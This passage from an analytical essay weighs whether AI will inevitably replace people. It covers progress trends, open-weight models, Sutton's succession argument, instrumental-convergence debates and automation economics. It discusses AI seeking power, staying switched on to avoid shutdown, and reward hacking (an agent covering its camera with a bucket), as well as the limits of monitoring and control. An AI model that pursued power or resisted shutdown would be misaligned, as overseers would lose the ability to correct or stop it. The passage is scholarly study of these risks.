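METR's trend does not measure cost, physical skill or actual use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model with freely downloadable weights scored three points below the leading closed model at 60 per cent of the price, which suggests that buyers can soon get almost the same ability for less. METR's tasks involve no physical work, so a longer horizon is not evidence that a robot can lay bricks or nurse a patient. A hospital might also decide against using a capable system because its staff don't trust it or the law requires a doctor.

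### How long progress can last

AI progress depends on money, chips, energy and permission. The leading companies can sustain their enormous spending only while customers, lenders or investors fund it. Newsroom America describes Anthropic's recent stock-market listing as a blockbuster, so investors had not lost interest by the autumn of 2026. Most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and a war or an earthquake there could slow every developer at once. Large data centres also need a great deal of electricity, and power stations and grid connections often take years to build. Energy could therefore still limit progress even if, as Borretti remarks, computers need only electricity while a human being needs the whole biosphere.

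Companies, like governments, can decide whether to allow further AI progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI now carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says that rapid self-improvement by AI is not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. This is a statement of intent by a company with strong reasons to continue, but it treats the next stage as a choice.

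AI could also keep progress going by doing more of the research itself. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI was advancing there about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research by AI probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

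These findings support faster progress in the near future better than they support progress without limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two. Better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before. What happens afterwards depends on how strong the feedback is when the number of chips stays fixed. Suppose that one unit of improvement leads to r further units, which lead to r² more, and so on. The total is

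1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2, and progress fades unless somebody adds more chips. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Davidson raised his estimate of the feedback but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken it. He calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

The replacement argument does not depend on unlimited progress. Its second line, that AI will surpass people, would still be true if AI levelled off well above human ability. A ceiling would refute that line only if it were below human ability at some task that matters, and the chart cannot show where a ceiling is. METR sees no sign of slowing, and says that if it fitted an S-curve, small differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. Kurzweil and Modis faced the same difficulty.

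Rapid progress will probably continue for another year or two unless funding collapses or governments intervene. The trend is much less useful for predicting progress beyond that. Ten more years of doubling every 3.6 months would give a time horizon of more than a hundred million working years, and it is unclear what a task of that length would be.

### Whether people could stop it

Borretti bases his case for regulation on the industry's concentration. He says that there are few companies and that they all adopt the same methods at about the same time. They trained models to follow instructions in 2022 and 2023, then moved on to synthetic data and reasoning models, and have since focused mainly on reinforcement learning. This suggests that a regulator would not have to search the world for lone inventors.

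He also answers the objection that superintelligence is too valuable to give up. He thinks people would lose control of it and not share in the wealth, so it wouldn't be valuable to them. Rich countries also already block profitable activities that do far less harm, including house building. He argues that a society that makes a builder go through years of consultation can "absolutely regulate building a god". The comparison shows that governments can obstruct things, but it is less helpful on competition between countries, because a house that Britain does not build gives China no military advantage.

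The spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a more direct problem for his argument. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model had first scored as high as each leading open model on an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out in November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

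Other measures give longer delays. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months from METR's data, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in cybersecurity. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is wider. But even six months is very little time to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty.

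If the two companies Borretti counts stopped tomorrow, a Chinese developer with a model three months behind could carry on, and governments could not recall the copies of models people had already downloaded. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Still, the three-month gap measures how quickly followers catch up with models that already exist. It does not mean that they would reach superintelligence three months after the leaders stopped. Followers can copy methods that leaders have shown to work, but if the leaders stopped, they would have to find the next ones themselves. They also need many of the same scarce chips. The short gap Raschka describes makes existing models much harder to regulate, but Borretti mainly wants to prevent the next ones, and for those the chip supply may be easier to control than the weights.

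### Technologies that people held back

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that human-level AI is avoidable because technology results from human choices. He rejects the view, which he attributes to OpenAI's Sam Altman and others, that technology happens because it is possible. He says powerful motives drive these choices, but people can change those motives and have done so before. History partly supports his argument, although restraint has achieved quite different things in different cases.

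Restraint limited the spread of nuclear weapons but did not prevent their invention. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though many more could have made them. The test-ban treaty of 1963 moved much of the testing underground. But nearly all of this restraint came after the United States had built and used the bomb. If a few built superintelligence and many abstained, that would not satisfy someone who thinks the first superintelligence would be fatal.

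Human cloning is a better precedent for stopping something before it starts. After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has produced a verified cloned child since. Restraint has so far stopped that use of the technique and redirected it towards another, obtaining stem cells from cloned human embryos, which scientists in Oregon did in 2013. Restraint was easier with cloning than it would be with AI, because a cloned baby would bring its makers little money and no military power.

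The research group AI Impacts looks for what it calls resisted technological temptations, cases where people had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back. Three of its subjects are nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. Opposition and regulation greatly slowed nuclear power in the United States and ended it in Germany, while China kept building. Restraint has so far kept governments from trying geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, though a hotter climate could change that. Caution only delayed challenge trials for Covid-19, which began in Britain in 2021, after the first vaccines were in use.

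The best reply to Lovely is that none of these technologies benefited its users as quickly and as widely as AI does. A company or an army without good AI may fall behind within a year, while a country without cloned babies loses nothing to one that has them. AI also improves gradually, so no single model release marks a clear stopping point the way a nuclear test or a cloned birth does. And research tends to reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so a limit on computing power would have to become stricter over time to keep working.

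This reply shows that stopping AI would be harder than it was to stop most past technologies, but it doesn't show that stopping AI would be impossible. Much of the reward comes from existing AI or specialised systems, and governments could allow those while forbidding the very large training runs most likely to lead to superintelligence. That would be closer to how cloning is treated than to a ban on AI. It would require inspectors who could find large data centres and check how they were being used, and governments that wanted the inspections to succeed. Such a ban might eventually fail, as predicted in the reply to Lovely. But if it lasted even eleven years, people who now call superintelligence 10-inevitable would be wrong.

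## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

An AI that surpassed people at every intellectual task would not yet govern them. It would also need power. Richard Sutton, a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, thinks that power follows intelligence in the long run. He gave his reasons in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. They form four steps:

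1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is "no consensus about how the world should be run".
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will go beyond the human level and reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, "the most intelligent things around would gain resources and power".

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Succession here means that something other than present-day humans comes to hold most of the power over the future.

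The steps as he worded them do not quite establish this conclusion, because AI systems could keep gaining power without ever holding most of it. Suppose they start with none of the world's resources, and every ten years they close half the gap between their share and 40 per cent. Their share rises to 20 per cent, then to 30, 35 and 37.5. They gain resources for ever, as step four requires, but never hold a majority. People could also grow richer and more powerful over the same period.

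Sutton presumably meant that the most intelligent things end up with most of the power. Rewording step four this way makes the conclusion follow. But the reworded step is the missing premise again, AG(superintelligence → AF succession), which means that every possible future containing superintelligence leads to succession. The other three steps only help to show that superintelligence will arrive and that nobody will stop it, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on step four.

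A smaller problem is that step one describes the world in 2025, but the conclusion needs that description to stay true until nobody could prevent succession any longer. Such conditions can change. In 1944 no international body inspected nuclear plants, but by 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency existed to do so. People can also agree on a single limit without agreeing about how the world should be run. Governments that disagreed about almost everything else banned the cloning of babies. Superintelligence might even create the missing central authority, if one state used it to dominate the others and then restricted the technology.

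Sutton is much less definite about what succession would be like. He told Patel that it could bring "good outcomes as well as less good outcomes, bad outcomes", and he wants any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". That wish is hard to reconcile with inevitability. Succession is inevitable only if people can't stop it by refusing, and in that case their consent changes little. He may mean that each person could choose how to live in a world that AI runs, but that is a much smaller freedom than being able to refuse succession.

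Patel accepted all four steps and still thought people should try to influence the result. He compared AI to future generations of humans. He said nobody would be comfortable handing power to a generation of Nazis just because they were human and would come next.

### People and other animals

The best evidence for step four is the control people have over other animals. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide. If people gained this control through greater intelligence, something far more intelligent than people might gain similar control over them.

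It is less clear that individual intelligence made humans powerful. Patel raised with Sutton the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory that each generation copies its elders and makes small improvements. Henrich's example is seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat without poisoning anyone, and no one could work all this out alone. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people with brains much like ours were fairly rare and used stone tools. The economist Glen Weyl goes further in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), arguing that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems.

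Even if Henrich's theory is right, people may not have an advantage over AI, because AI systems may be better at pooling knowledge. Sutton imagines an AI that sends copies of itself to study different subjects and then absorbs what they have learned. He thinks this would be powerful but risky, since a returning copy could bring back viruses or hidden goals that take over the original. Even a less ambitious version would pass on knowledge faster than people do, because children take years to learn from their elders.

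A more important difference is that people can use AI, whereas gorillas could never use human inventions. People also begin with the ability to train AI, own it and switch it off, and gorillas never had such control over humans. The comparison with animals does not show how long people would keep these advantages.

### Clever people and rich people

Sutton told Patel that most people have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, suggesting that people have less control to lose than they think. But his remark also counts against step four, because the few who do control nuclear weapons are not usually the most intelligent people in their countries.

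Studies also link higher intelligence to more money, with some exceptions. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, used a survey that has followed a large group of Americans since their youth, and found that each extra IQ point raised a person's income by between $234 and $616 a year, other things being equal. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure based on 7,403 of these people, gives the correlation between intelligence scores and later income as 0.30, which means that the scores account for about 9 per cent of the variation in income.

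Zagorsky found even less connection between intelligence and wealth, which is what people own rather than what they earn. According to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), people of below-average intelligence were about as wealthy as higher scorers in similar circumstances. But if intelligence makes people rich by getting them into better circumstances, comparing people in the same circumstances will miss that effect.

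The evidence is mixed for people at the very top of society. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Ability and wages were strongly linked overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports that, in the same study, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability. This comparison is closer to a measure of power than wages are, because it includes members of parliament, who make the laws.

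Finnish data do not show the plateau. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) used similar military tests and found that the link between ability and earnings became steeper near the top. He could not explain why the two countries differed. But even in Finland, only 29 per cent of the top 1 per cent of earners scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. A clever person has a better chance of a high income, but inheritance, ambition, luck and other people's trust also help many less clever people get one.

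All these studies compare people with other people, and a defender of step four can reply that a superintelligence would be very different from a person with a high IQ. Height may be a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, because all of them are tall, but any of them would still beat a team of six-year-olds. Similarly, differences in intelligence might matter little within the narrow human range but be decisive across a wider one. People also have similar lifespans, need sleep and cannot copy themselves, while AI systems have none of these limits.

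This reply is a good reason not to extrapolate from Zagorsky's Americans to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the gap between superintelligence and people would be like the gap between species. To show that, its defenders need to know how large the gap would be and whether people could make up for it with tools, including AI itself.

### Power for whom

A capable agent often gains resources for someone else. When a fund manager doubles a client's money, the client keeps the gains minus a fee, and a trading program doesn't take a fee at all. If a company's AI invents a profitable drug, the company owns the patent, and its shareholders can spend the proceeds without understanding the chemistry. So even if AI systems earned most of the money in the world, people could still own nearly all of it.

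Ownership may mean little, though, if the owner cannot understand or overrule what the agent does. Monarchies had this problem whenever a child inherited the throne and an adult ruled for him. Philippe of Orléans governed France for the young Louis XV and ended the regency when the king came of age in 1723. Richard of Gloucester became protector of the twelve-year-old Edward V of England in 1483 and within three months was king himself. Both men were more capable than the children they served, but how they used their power depended on their aims and on whether anyone could stop them.

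The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They separate capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool. They therefore reject charts that place insects, apes, humans and superintelligent machines on a single scale of intelligence, because people can add their tools' abilities to their own and the other animals on the chart mostly cannot.

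Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they dispute that this must give AI great power. In their view, people lose control only if capable systems gain great power and then use it against human interests. Most people who worry about superintelligence assume that nobody can prevent the gain in power, so they try to give AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the gain through ordinary engineering methods, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it while it runs, stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit, and making its actions reversible.

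In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not rely on a person approving every AI decision. They expect that person to become a rubber stamp, or the company to lose business to a less careful rival. The same competitive pressure could also weaken the safety methods they do favour. They respond that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and that regulation has stopped companies from competing by cutting safety before, in industries from steamboats to meatpacking. That may be right for most businesses, but they leave out military AI, where a rival's advantage is most frightening and power is most directly at stake.

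Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI could be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people acting with its help. This is nearly true by definition, since a person who has an AI can always do what it recommends, so the two together should be at least as capable as the AI alone. In chess, as they acknowledge, the person can hardly do better than follow the AI's recommendations. Such a person adds nothing to the play and keeps only the right to choose the game and to stop it. Whether people hold power in a world like that depends on how secure this right is, which comparing their abilities with AI's does not show.

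The dispute continued in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to far outperform humans in relatively few real tasks, as it has in chess. Research mathematics now looks like it could be one of them, but proving theorems does not in itself bring an AI money, votes or territory. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is a normal technology as the fundamental question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the view that people can control AI safely without giving it the right goals. Another critic suggests, in *AI is not normal technology* (2026), that their essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that wish has no bearing on whether it is.

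In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that rival worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Both sides run this risk here. If "intelligence" just means the ability to get one's way in the world, step four is true by definition and gives no information about systems that are good at mathematics. If AI always counts as a tool, people can never lose power to it, no matter how little they still decide.

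### Whether AI would seek power

Step four would be easier to believe if almost any intelligent agent would try to gain power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some means serve so many goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch coffee if it's off. Money, computing power and influence would help with most other goals.

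Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two gaps in the argument that AI will seize power. An agent may have a use for power without pursuing it, or pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money and hopes for a monthly salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who predicts that AI will seize power has to show that it would lack such competing values or hold them too weakly to matter.

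Whether an agent seeks power also depends on the downsides of pursuing it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help Gallow with many things, but he won't attempt it because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. One might answer that the downsides of seeking power would be much smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the downsides are small without knowing what the agent wants. He is right about downsides in general, but the chance of failure falls as ability rises, whatever the agent's goals are.

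Many researchers expect trouble because training can give AI systems the wrong goals. Thorstad describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. He grants that such failures will continue, but points out that the known cases fall far short of a wish to disempower humanity and often involve very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence about a superintelligent agent, because what a model says in a conversation can differ from what it does when it has tools and a target to meet.

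In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the prediction mathematically. In a simplified version of their reasoning, an agent can either shut itself down, which leads to one final state, or keep running and settle in any of three others. If the four states receive different rewards at random, each is equally likely to have the highest, so the agent does best by staying on in three cases out of four. Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as how well an agent could expect to do from its present position, averaged over the goals it might have. By this definition, staying on gives the agent more power. They conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

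Thorstad replies by adding a place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave once it enters and where it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 96 of the 100 states, the state with the highest reward is there 96 per cent of the time. By the same counting argument, most agents would go to Dreamland. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If agents would not go, because a sensible agent would regard the Dreamland states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to how agents behave, including whether they resist shutdown.

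Thorstad also doubts that random goals are relevant. There are many ways to harm an old lady at a crossing and few ways to help her, but adding more harmful options would not make him more likely to choose one. His upbringing shaped his values, just as training shapes an AI's. This is a strong objection to the counting argument, but it is less reassuring about AI itself, since developers cannot yet be sure which values their training has produced.

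Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's goals are random, and still finds little support for Bostrom's view. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia that faces a single choice between two acts with different expected results. For every set of desires that favours one act, a mirror-image set favours the other, so each act is equally likely to be the better one for her, even if one would bring her more resources.

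Gallow finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her present desires, and to prefer acts that give her more choices later. To illustrate the third bias, suppose she can take one prize today or wait and pick from nine others. Today's prize is her favourite of the ten only one time in ten, so she waits nine times out of ten. But a bias towards more choices doesn't always favour survival. In another of his examples, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and if she survives she gets the same choice again. The bias favours roulette because it offers more possible choices.

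Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false". Southan, Ward and Semler reject one of the parts Gallow accepts in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers Thorstad and Gallow by defending part of the original idea. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of possible results, including gambles. On several ways of making "larger" precise, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. Yet many positions cannot be ranked at all. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of these two powers:

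| | Rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely | Raise one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving the others at 1 in 12 each |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | Certain to be satisfied | Satisfied 11 times in 12 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | Satisfied 1 time in 9 | Satisfied 1 time in 4 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the power to rule something out, while one that is hard to please prefers the power to promote something. Nobody can predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind it is.

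The difficulty largely disappears when an agent could gain absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked could achieve its goals, whatever they were, at least as well as it could from any other position. Tarsney therefore expects most agents to find near-absolute power tempting, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest has no realistic chance of total control.

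Sutton's first and fourth steps can both be true, but the evidence for the first removes some of the support for the fourth. The first step describes a world of many powers with nobody in charge, and the stronger the evidence for that, the further any single AI is from absolute power. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to anyone who asked for a different topping, each of them can get any pizza. Conflict begins when they want different things and will not give way.

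These philosophers are mainly discussing whether AI is dangerous, which is a different question from whether succession is inevitable. Tarsney says that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, but Sutton's conclusion requires near certainty. Refuting the claim that AI would seek power would not refute step four, though, because Sutton never says that AI has to want power. People might give it more and more authority because it does the work well, until they could no longer take that authority back.

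### Evidence that could decide it

Experiments can test some of this disagreement. Researchers can give agents a task and see whether they collect more money, computing power or access than the task needs. These tests are informative when the agent believes that nobody is watching, or when seeking power has drawbacks and may fail. If more capable models overreached more often under the same training, that would support step four. If the tendency shrank as models improved, that would support Thorstad's view that learning narrows such errors.

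Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They say that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction needs a demanding test. In one evaluation they discuss, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could lose a £20 bonus to charity, so neither result shows whether an AI could persuade a guard to open a door.

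Companies and governments could also record how much authority their AI systems have and how often people take it back. A firm that lets an AI manage its purchasing, then withdraws the permission and keeps operating, has kept its power. If firms found they could not withdraw such permissions without collapsing, their legal ownership would be much less reassuring.

The comparison with other species is harder to test before superintelligence exists, but trends across successive AI models would be informative. In the Swedish data, higher ability stopped going with higher income near the top, while in the Finnish data the link grew stronger. Researchers could look for either pattern by having each new model run businesses or negotiate contracts in competition with people assisted by the same model. As long as the assisted people win or keep up, AI is adding to human power. If AI systems working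 alone began to win by a margin that grew with each generation, the gap between AI and people would be starting to look like a gap between species.

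## Degree of replacement: work

People could lose their paid work, lose their influence over society or go extinct. These three degrees of replacement do not have to occur together. A pensioner has no job but still votes, while a forced labourer works all day and has no influence. Each degree also needs its own argument. Whether machines will do all the work depends largely on costs and customers' preferences. Whether people would then keep any influence depends on who controls property, governments and armies, and whether they would survive depends on what those in control want.

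The argument about work is the easiest to make because it doesn't require AI to seek power, only employers to prefer whatever does the job best for the money. Its usual conclusion is full automation, meaning that machines can do every paid task at least as well and as cheaply as people.

### The case for full automation

The boldest version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue roughly as follows:

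1. People discover technologies in a largely fixed order, because each one depends on earlier ones.
2. If a technology offers large and quick advantages, somebody will build it.
3. AI agents that replace workers offer larger advantages than tools that assist them.
4. So full automation is coming.

"The Future of AI Is Already Written" compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay its arrival. On this view, a company can hasten full automation or leave it to others, but cannot prevent it.

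Barnett and colleagues' main evidence for a fixed order is that inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day in 1876. They add that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

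The essay also cites the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed separately for more than 10,000 years before they met in 1519. Yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and standing armies. The essay concludes that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

To support the claim about incentives, they list bans that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They explain away the restraint shown over nuclear power and human cloning by saying that nuclear power has good substitutes and cloning would take decades to give anyone an edge.

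The claim about agents rests on an example. A vacuum cleaner makes a cleaner faster, but every room still needs a person in it. A factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The authors think the same logic covers virtually every job. The example explains why agents could spread so widely once they work. It doesn't show that a robot would cost less than a cleaner, or that customers in every other trade would care as little about who does the work as a hotel does about who cleans its floors.

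### Replies to the essay

Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the Mechanize essay section by section. Its title compares the essay's authors to John Calvin, who taught that God decides in advance who will be saved. Both sides have a commercial interest. The Mechanize essay ends by advertising jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep individual people competitive.

Drago's best historical example is the wheel. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, and the Maya built a causeway more than sixty miles long with no wheeled vehicles to use on it. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals, but people could have pushed barrows. Barnett and colleagues might reply that they claim only that technologies arrive in roughly the same order everywhere, and that Mexico did eventually adopt the wheel. Drago calls this kind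 of answer unfalsifiable, because any missing technology might still turn up later. He is right about a claim with no time limit. But wheeled vehicles reached Mexico with a conquering army, which supports the view that a society can neglect a useful technology only until it meets another society that uses it.

Renewable energy is a harder case for the essay. Governments subsidised wind and solar power long before either could compete with coal, and the subsidies helped make them competitive. This is differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up safer technologies so that they arrive before more harmful ones or replace them. The essay's argument can also account for this case, because it allows for choice where a good substitute exists, and solar electricity runs appliances as well as electricity from coal does.

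The main dispute is whether people with AI tools could be a good substitute for agents working alone. Drago expects a large "countermarket" of workers who will pay for tools that keep them employable. With so many customers, the makers of these tools could improve them quickly and cut their prices, as the makers of solar panels did. Barnett and colleagues would answer that if a cleaning tool needs a person, the number of people available limits how many rooms it can clean. Drago doesn't promise that assisted people would stay competitive at every task forever, and he warns that the countermarket would shrink if too many of its customers lost their incomes first. His examples show that people can change which technology comes first, perhaps by decades, but they give less reason to think that full automation will never come.

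Another objection is that single decisions can redirect history. In September 1983 Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Mechanize could reply that Petrov affected the use of nuclear weapons, not their invention. That is fair, but it makes the thesis much narrower, because Mechanize wrote that the future course of civilisation is already fixed, and a nuclear war would have changed it.

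Humanity might also become better at acting together, and could then choose its technologies much as a company chooses its products. The authors would presumably expect that to take centuries, while automation takes decades. The history they cite doesn't rule it out, but anyone who relies on better coordination needs a reason to think it could happen in time.

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, one of the three, described a future in which AI does nearly all the work, people keep only nominal power, and the machines eventually stop obeying them. He thought this would be very bad but did not put its probability above 50 per cent, mainly because people could use AI to foresee and avoid it. Critics see a contradiction with the 2025 essay, but it is only partial, because he considered the loss of control avoidable in 2023 and now calls automation inevitable. Still, if people can use AI to foresee and avoid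 one bad outcome, the essay should explain why they couldn't also use it to keep the jobs they want.

*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts most of the argument about technology but objects to what Mechanize infers from it. India, Canada and Australia were all going to leave British rule eventually, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, whereas India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. So even if full automation is certain, hastening it is a choice with consequences, and the people who make that choice need to defend it.

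### Why people might still have work

Suppose Mechanize is right and machines learn to do every job better than people. It seems obvious that nobody would then hire a person. Economists have a standard reason to doubt this, which a small example illustrates. A person and an AI system can each make two goods, A and B:

| | A per hour | B per hour | A given up to make one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
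| AI system | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The AI is better at making both A and B. But its owner gives up 10 A for each B it makes, while the person gives up only 1 A. Because the person gives up less to make a B, economists say that the person has a comparative advantage in B.

If the owner wants ten B, the AI could make them in an hour, leaving the owner with ten B and no A. Alternatively, ten people could each spend an hour making one B and sell it to the owner for 5 A. The AI would make 100 A in that hour, so after paying 50 A, the owner would have ten B and 50 A. Each person would earn 5 A for an hour in which they could have made only 1 A themselves. Both the owner and the workers gain at any price between 1 A and 10 A.

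Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* applies comparative advantage to medicine. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, and a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Society does best if the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. This depends on computing power being scarce. If it were unlimited, one AI could do the engineering while another saw the patient.

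However, comparative advantage also limits what people can earn. In the table, the AI can make either one B or 10 A in six minutes, so its owner will never trade more than 10 A for a B. Suppose B sold for 50 A when only people could make it. Once the AI can make B too, their wage falls from 50 A an hour to at most 10 A. If a later system makes 100 A or 100 B an hour, the limit falls to 1 A, and people gain nothing from trading with its owner.

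If the original AI system rents for £10 an hour, six minutes of its time cost £1, which is the most an employer will pay the worker for an hour. If the rent drops to £1, the highest hourly wage drops to 10p. The worker can still buy 10 A with it, because A has become cheaper too, but 10p buys much less of anything that AI has not made cheaper, such as land. So people could have a comparative advantage and a job and still not earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the general point that the principle determines who does which task, but wages can still go to zero.

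Horses are the usual warning that comparative advantage may not protect workers from replacement. They kept theirs in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but city land and their keepers' time had become worth more in other uses. Noahpinion accepts that AI could do something similar by bidding up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Its optimism about jobs rests partly on its expectation that governments will prevent this, and it favours limits on the land and energy that data centres may use.

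Employing someone also has costs beyond the wage. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* points out that nobody employs chimpanzees, because communicating with them and training them costs too much. In the example above, a worker saves the owner six minutes of AI time. If the AI had to spend seven minutes explaining the job and checking the result, the owner would not hire that person even if they worked for free.

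### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, has worked out what these limits would mean for a whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and that the total supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. The quantity X of any kind of work is

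X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the computing power, and α is how much computing power it takes to replace one unit of human labour. A high α can stand for a job that machines do badly, or one where customers would need a great deal of persuading.

Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work grows with it or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national defence. Output can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts, the work of judges and, he suggests, academic economics.

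In the model, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. If only people grew food, for instance, the food supply would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded. Food would become so expensive that moving computing power into farming would be profitable. This is compatible with the rule that each side specialises in what it does best, because the rule doesn't require both to specialise. When one trading partner is much bigger than the other, it makes both goods.

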